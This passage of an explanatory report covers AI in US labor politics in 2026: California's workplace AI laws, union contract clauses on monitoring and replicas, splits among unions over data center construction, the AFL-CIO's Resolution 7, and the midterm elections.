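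SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and directs the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring. The study could be more useful than the layoff notices because it could also show whether hiring has slowed.

Two bills that Newsom had signed earlier in September go further than requiring human review. They bar the California State University from replacing faculty with AI and require public school employees to be people. Both cover particular jobs at public employers, whose budgets the state largely controls. Extending them to private companies would be a much bigger step.

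Shuler called the package "an essential step forward" and said it was won against a massive corporate lobbying campaign. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that until then there had been "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is too strong, because the quota law already covered warehouses and the civil rights regulations covered discrimination. But most monitored workers in the state had no specific protection from an ordinary software mistake.

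### How many union contracts cover monitoring

Unions can seek protections through their contracts, which don't need a governor's approval. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who ran the 2024 survey on monitoring, worked with YouGov to survey 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. He asked whether their contract required employers to provide any of six protections around monitoring or automated tools, such as giving notice or letting workers dispute a decision. Members could also answer that they didn't know or that their contract required none of these.

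In all, 38 percent reported at least one such provision and 42 percent didn't know, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The remaining 20 percent presumably had none. If everyone who gave an answer was right, the true share is between 38 and 80 percent, depending on how many of the unsure members had a provision.

Notice was the most common provision, reported by 23 percent of members. Eighteen percent said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12 percent could correct mistakes in it. Most members with any provision reported only one or two. A worker who gets only notice may learn that a scanner is counting idle minutes but be unable to correct a wrong count.

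Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a provision, at 51 percent, compared with 36 percent for contracts from 2024 and 2025. This is surprising, since AI became a much bigger subject after 2022. The difference may come from which unions were negotiating in each period. Unions also seem to have been limiting workplace technology well before ChatGPT, which fits Shuler's description of bargaining over new tools as something they have long done.

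Provisions were about 7 percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike, and where it had invited members to bargaining sessions. Both links remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for industry, union and members' backgrounds. A strike threat may win better terms, but a union that can organize a strike may also be better at telling members what is in their contract.

The provisions weren't concentrated where monitoring was most common. Retail workers reported above-average monitoring in the 2024 survey, but retail union members were among the least likely to report contract protection. Members in finance, information and professional services were among the most likely. The comparison covers only nine industries, and some samples were tiny, with 23 members in financial services. This gives reason to doubt that bargaining reaches the most heavily monitored workers first,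 but it can't show how large the gap is.

Black and Hispanic union members were more likely than white members to report a contract provision. Black and Hispanic workers also report more monitoring, so in this respect contracts seem to reach the people who need them.

Members with a provision in their contract tended to understand monitoring better and have more say over technology. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the contract was the cause, because active members may be more likely both to know their contract and to speak up at work. Only 38 percent of all members agreed that they had meaningful input into technology, and 34 percent disagreed, so union membership doesn't guarantee the "voice at the table" that Shuler has been asking for since 2023.

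### Three clauses

The survey counted provisions without reading them, and their value depends on what triggers them and what the worker gets.

The Teamsters' national contract with the delivery company UPS has long contained a rule much like SB 947's. UPS can't dismiss a driver solely on information from GPS or a successor system, unless the driver has been dishonest. If a truck's tracker recorded a 40-minute stop that the driver couldn't account for, UPS would need other evidence to dismiss the driver, such as a supervisor's observation or a customer's complaint. If UPS dismissed the driver without it, the union could file a grievance, and the driver could win back the job and lost pay.

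The exception for dishonesty matters because if the driver reported a lunch break at a time when the truck was moving, UPS could call that a false record instead of a mistake. The dispute would then be about intent, but the driver would have a union representative to argue it. The Teamsters, who had negotiated this kind of limit for their own members, later helped win a similar one for workers without a contract by co-sponsoring SB 947.

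The Culinary Union in Las Vegas has a contract clause that applies when technology threatens jobs. Shuler has cited the union's success in making casinos give workers advance notice of new technology, according to Bloomberg Government. The union's 2023 contracts with the large resort companies also provide severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a job. A bartender with 12 years at a resort would get $24,000 and could try for another position with the company.

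This would make it slower and more expensive for a resort to replace a bartender with a robot, though it wouldn't prevent it. The extra money would go to the worker who lost the job. As with layoff announcements, it would be hard to prove what caused the job loss. A resort could install the robot, wait for a quiet season and then cut two bartenders, citing slow business. The notice helps because the union would know when the robot arrived and could object if layoffs followed soon after.

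The third clause deals with copying a person. Since 2023, the contract with SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. The request must describe the intended use reasonably specifically, so an actor who agrees to appear in one film hasn't agreed to every sequel. When a studio uses a replica in the production that employed the actor, it pays based on the days the actor would otherwise have worked, which removes much of the saving from using a replica.

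The clause is weaker for invented performers who resemble nobody, since no individual can refuse, but the union still gets notice and a chance to bargain. SAG-AFTRA tested a similar duty in the video game industry in May 2025, when it filed a federal labor charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had agreed to the use. The union objected that the company had replaced performers' work without notifying the union or bargaining with it. A charge is only an accusation, but this one shows how a union can challenge a use of AI even when the person being copied or their heirs do not object.

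It is harder for researchers to count how often employers have broken these clauses or been penalized for it, because unions and employers settle most grievances privately and arbitrators' rulings often stay private too. That privacy lets a union resolve a driver's case in weeks.

Contracts also expire, and the actors' and screenwriters' 2023 terms on AI were both up for renegotiation in 2026, as Weykamp noted in April. Renegotiating lets a union respond to better AI without waiting for legislators, but it also gives the employer a chance to win back concessions. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government said employers mainly want flexibility and ask for language that preserves management's right to decide on technology. Even with such language, employers would still have to give the union notice and discuss the effects on workers, said Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green. An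 employer that can't predict what software it will use in three years has a reasonable case for avoiding detailed rules, though workers face the same uncertainty with less control over it.

### Reach and enforcement

About 14.7 million Americans belong to unions. If the survey's 38 percent holds for all of them, roughly 5.6 million know of a provision on monitoring in their contract, or 4 percent of wage and salary workers. Even at the upper limit of 80 percent, the share would be only 8 percent. California has about 18 million employees, so SB 947 could reach more people on its first day than all such provisions combined. It would still leave out the great majority of workers in other states, and Congress could override it.

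Contracts have an advantage in enforcement because a union has staff or elected representatives in the workplace who know the clause, hear about problems and have a reason to pursue them. New York City's bias-audit law had nobody in that position. California's fine against Amazon shows that a public agency can do better, but the state has far more workplaces than inspectors.

State laws and union contracts can work together. A warehouse union could prepare a grievance using the work-speed data that California law entitles workers to see, and a steward could tell a dismissed member what the SB 947 notice should contain. In October 2025, Shuler said workers needed both contract protections and heavy legal penalties for misuse of AI, according to People's World. A non-union worker in California will have the law's protection but must find out about it alone, and a non-union retail clerk in a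 state without such a law has neither protection.

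## Unions, employers and politicians who disagree

Unions also disagree about what they want from AI companies, because AI affects their members' work in different ways. Electricians can earn a good living building data centers, while call center agents fear the software that runs in them. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell University, as saying "there is no single voice for labor".

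### The building trades

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members, is the AI industry's closest ally in the labor movement. On March 11, 2026, NABTU and OpenAI agreed to expand apprenticeships and cooperate on policy and project approvals (NABTU, 2026). The first project under that deal followed on April 20, eight days before Shuler's speech. More than 2,500 union tradespeople and apprentices will build The Barn, a data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026).

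OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, according to GBCA, a contractors' association. The building trades and their contractors already spend $2.5 billion a year on training, so the unions gain far more from building data centers than from OpenAI's money. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) cites union officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40 percent of members' hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local near Washington. Other work has been scarce, and private nonresidential construction spending outside data centers fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June, according to Mills Rodrigo.

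Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters, told Levy that if his union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a good argument against a boycott, since non-union contractors would take the jobs, but a weaker one against a moratorium, which would legally stop those contractors too. McManus also understates the unions' influence. They lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and they speak up for projects at hostile town meetings. NABTU's chief of staff says in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), "It's helpful to have us in the room."

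Critics reply that the jobs won't last. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, warned of a short burst of union work "at the cost of the decimation of many, many long-term jobs" (Truthout, 2026). Don Slaiman of the Washington-area electricians' union disputes that the work is temporary. In *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026), he says that the union has contracts running years ahead and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment.

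The Barn should have 450 permanent onsite jobs, according to Global Construction Review, compared with 2,500 in construction. Most of the builders will need another project afterwards, so Slaiman's case depends on companies continuing to invest.

Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, objects to data centers on historical grounds in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). About 80 percent of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of World War II, compared with 11 percent now. Lerner says that when union members moved to Washington's subway project in the 1970s and 1980s, non-union companies took over more of the ordinary building work. Data centers could have the same effect. The unions can answer that they had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025, but those totals don't show whether non-union companies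 are taking a larger share of the work on schools, offices and apartments.

### The teachers

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) works with AI companies while asking the government to restrain them. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are providing $23 million for its National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City, which trains teachers to use AI. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, argues that teachers should be "in the driver's seat". If schools adopt AI anyway, teachers who understand it can better judge which uses help pupils and which to refuse.

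Lois Weiner, an author and union activist, told Truthout that the union made these decisions without an informed debate among its members. Trevor Griffey, an officer of an AFT local in California, thinks the national union spends too much effort helping teachers adapt and too little organizing them. The companies also have a commercial interest, since teachers who learn on their products may bring those products into classrooms.

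Despite the money, Weingarten said in September that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *LABOR NEWS—AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. That goes well beyond Shuler's complaints about monitoring and layoffs. But Weingarten doesn't support a data center moratorium, and says the AFT is deferring to the AFL-CIO on it.

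### Unions that want to slow construction

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data center construction until the federal government had set safeguards. The best reason to support it is that a pause would give AI companies an incentive to accept rules, and they have little incentive while they can build without them. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down" and put rules in place first.

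| Union | Position on pausing data center construction |
|---|---|
| Electrical workers (IBEW), Shuler's own union | Opposed, and asked its 900,000 members to lobby against it |
| Teachers (AFT) | Doesn't support it |
| State and local government staff (AFSCME) | Will consider supporting state and local pauses |
| Flight attendants (AFA) | President wants a slowdown |
| University professors (AAUP), part of the AFT | Supports the Sanders bill |
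| National Nurses United | Supports the Sanders bill |
| Office and professional employees (OPEIU) | President wants unions to oppose construction |

As of June, the flight attendants had not formally endorsed the bill, though Truthout listed them among the bill's supporters in August. Mills Rodrigo reports that Tyler Turner, the OPEIU's president, objects to data centers because of the technology they make possible.

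Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, replies in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that data centers will also serve hospitals and universities. A pause on new data centers would also be poorly targeted at the problems Shuler describes. A warehouse that already tracks idle minutes could keep doing so without a new data center, and its workers would benefit only if the pause pushed Congress to pass workplace rules.

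### The convention's compromise

The AFL-CIO had to reconcile these positions at its convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. Its *Resolution 7* (2026), which Axios says delegates passed easily, combines the eight AI principles with a section on "responsible data center growth". Delegates demanded that companies build, operate and maintain data centers in the United States with union labor. They also wanted data centers to conserve energy and water and pay their fair share of the costs.

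The electricians and the nurses could both vote for the resolution partly because it never mentions a moratorium. It also gave construction unions an endorsement of growth, while their critics got conditions on that growth and a statement that workers should decide "how and whether" companies develop AI. The resolution leaves fair taxation to be settled "on a state-by-state basis", which avoided a dispute because construction unions had worked to keep a sales tax exemption for data centers in Virginia.

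The compromise is weakest when a developer meets only some of the conditions. If a company hired union electricians but refused to pay for the extra power lines, the electricians could cite the resolution to support the project, and local government workers could cite it to oppose the project. Nelson said the resolution fell short and called for all the unions to meet and plan for AI together instead of reacting to it.

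Affiliates set their own policies, so AFSCME was able to go further two months after the vote. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) opposes state and local subsidies and tells the union's affiliates to consider supporting moratoriums. Delegates approved the text in August, with a promise to pursue these goals within the AFL-CIO.

### Who should own the gains

After the convention, Eleanor Mueller of Semafor asked Shuler about President Trump's suggestion that AI companies give the government shares so that the public would receive part of the returns. Some people on the left had raised similar ideas. Shuler said that Trump's schemes of this kind "seem to never manifest", at least not to the benefit of working people, and that public shareholding was not the unions' vision of a fairer economy.

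She prefers to use guardrails, bargaining and a say for workers in AI design to change how companies make their profits. Resolution 7 adds a stronger safety net, which employers and technology companies would help provide, and economic policies that let workers share the gains.

Unlike union bargaining, public ownership could pay people who have no employer, such as graduates whom no company hires. But the amounts could be modest. Brady put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. A 10 percent stake would have been worth about $97 billion, or roughly $280 for each person in the country, and the government could sell it only once. Shares also wouldn't protect anyone from unfair dismissal, and a government that owned them might hesitate to pass rules that lowered their price. Shuler's plan and public ownership could work together, but she presented hers as the more responsible choice.

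### The case from employers and AI companies

**New jobs.** Sam Altman called the demand for computing power one of the biggest opportunities in generations to "reindustrialize the United States". Oracle (2026) describes The Barn project in Michigan as the largest economic investment in the state's history. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) says the companies worked in partnership with the community, but Truthout reports that many residents and local lawmakers opposed the project.

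AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* counters that traveling electricians often fill the best-paid construction jobs and that some data center workers are temps without benefits. A bigger difficulty is that the construction boom can't by itself offset the displacement Goldman forecasts. Data centers and their suppliers employ tens of thousands of union members, by the AFL-CIO's count, while Goldman's March forecast implies more than a million displaced workers a year.

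**Productivity.** Amazon says its injuries fell while its deliveries got faster, and the company that ordered its developers to double their output got twice as many code changes. Shawn Fain, president of the auto workers' union, doesn't dispute that technology can raise output, but he objects to the "corporate narrative" that companies should use it to cut jobs and increase profits. The dispute is about who controls the time saved. If AI raised a team's output per hour by 25 percent, the team could do 40 hours' work in 32. The employer could then offer a four-day week at the same pay, or keep the 40-hour week and dismiss a fifth of the team.

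Makers of self-driving vehicles offer the clearest argument that AI could make work safer. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the truck company Aurora, calls trucking "a very dangerous job" with many health problems. Transportation incidents caused 38 percent of workplace deaths in 2024, though many of these didn't involve trucks. If self-driving trucks crashed much less often than human drivers, they could save more workers' lives than any rule on scanners.

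The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. Peter Finn, a union vice president, says robotaxis are designed to "get rid of the driver" at the expense of public safety. An operator could catch mistakes while the technology is new, but would also be at risk in any crash. Comparing crash rates with and without an operator would show when operators no longer make the vehicles safer. After that, the rule would mainly protect jobs, which is a legitimate aim but has to be argued for separately.

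The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, formed partly to push back on increased scrutiny, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). Employers have complained more specifically about state laws, including the cost of Colorado's risk assessments.

The cost depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a warehouse dismisses 200 people a year on the basis of software records, and a manager paid $50 an hour spends an hour checking each case. Human review would cost $10,000 a year, a small expense for a large employer. Testing every scheduling and hiring program for bias could cost far more, especially for a small company. A limit on work speed could be the most expensive rule, because it would reduce what each worker produces. Employers therefore have a stronger case against some of Shuler's guardrails than against requiring a human to make the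 final decision.

### Critics who want unions to go further

Lerner thinks unions are missing a chance to grow. In his experience, they grow when they join a larger movement, and he sees one in the campaign against data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites Annenberg surveys in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July. Mills Rodrigo likewise argues that unions can't make use of this anger unless they agree among themselves.

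Shuler's best defense for not joining the campaigns against data centers is that many people who oppose one nearby are worried about electricity bills, water and noise. They may have no opinion on whether software should fire warehouse workers. Joining the campaigns would also set the AFL-CIO against some of its largest affiliates, and the campaigners might not support workplace rules in return.

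Other critics care more about what unions ask for than about data centers. Griffey wants them to push for full employment or a universal income as well as regulation. Vishal Reddy, a union negotiator who also runs the group WorkFour, suggests testing which demands, including a four-day week and "AI dividends", workers care about most, and then putting money behind those. These proposals would help people who lose their jobs to AI, while most of the guardrails protect people who still have jobs. The proposals would also cost much more, and neither critic told Truthout how to pay for them.

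### Growth, China and the Trump administration

Trump presents AI as essential to future growth and to competition with China. According to Arbetsvärlden, he said in October that towns refusing data centers were choosing to fall behind and be poor. In a talk published by OpenAI, a speaker presented the administration's argument on labor, that foreign investment is bringing industry back and the Labor Department must supply the skilled workers. If rules delayed American developers and China moved ahead, the United States could lose the investment and the jobs.

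Levy reports that the construction unions also cite the race with China. This is a serious argument about building advanced models, but it has little to do with how employers manage their staff. It counts more against the Sanders bill than against Shuler's guardrails, because limits on data center construction could slow the training of new models, while requiring a manager to check a dismissal wouldn't.

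In September, the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* reported that Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Arbetsvärlden presents the remark as an answer to Shuler, but it isn't evidence of his view on jobs or monitoring. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

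Both parties are divided over AI. Axios names Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as Republicans who have become more critical of it. Jacobin reports that New York's Democratic governor imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July, and that the Republican governor of Texas later paused new grid connections until an audit was complete. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, celebrated Amazon's investment in data centers in 2025 but ordered tighter rules on the industry in August 2026.

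### AI in the midterm campaign

In April Shuler promised to make AI guardrails a key election issue, and in June she told Mueller that AI would be "the driving issue". She planned to organize members through local labor councils and send them to lobby state legislatures, where she saw a better chance of success than in Washington.

By September, Shuler's main subject was the cost of living. In her annual address on September 1, she cited a poll in which 94 percent of workers said costs were too high, and she set a goal of 16 million votes from union members and their families. Gruenberg's account of the speech in *State of the Unions* (2026) doesn't mention AI.

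AI did come up in individual races. Fain talked about technology and jobs with Abdul El-Sayed, whom the auto workers helped elect to the Senate from Michigan. Build American AI, a group tied to a pro-AI political fund, had about $50 million and planned a campaign on data centers starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

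Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for 'Many vs. Mighty' Midterms* (2026) lists mostly older promises from union-backed insurgent candidates, including Medicare for All, a higher minimum wage, union rights and taxes on the rich. It does not list AI rules. Some of these promises would still help with the problems Shuler describes. Stronger union rights, for example, would make it easier to bargain over software.

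Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026) reports that voters elected 639 union members to public office, a record by the AFL-CIO's count. Gruenberg's *AFL-CIO* (2026) quotes Shuler's victory statement, which is about costs, wages and freedoms.

Union households favored Democrats by 22 points, compared with 8 points in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections* (2026). Union voters made up 15 percent of the electorate, by Gruenberg's account. If their preferences changed as much as those of union households, they added about 2 points to the Democrats' national margin:

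14 points × 0.15 = 2.1 points

That is enough to decide close races, but it doesn't show why people changed their votes. Prices, tariffs and war were also issues, and voters outside unions may have shifted just as much.

Lerner says that anger at data centers played a key role in the Democrats' victory. Mills Rodrigo reports that local ballot initiatives against data centers succeeded. This is the best evidence that the issue moved voters, because people voted on that question alone. But it doesn't show that the same anger decided races for Congress, or that voters want limits on AI at work. Pollsters could find out more by asking people which issues decided their vote, and researchers could compare candidates who campaigned on workplace AI with similar candidates who didn't.

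When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, though Trump can veto most of what they pass. Sanders wants them to pass an ambitious program for workers anyway and make any vetoes an issue in the 2028 presidential race.
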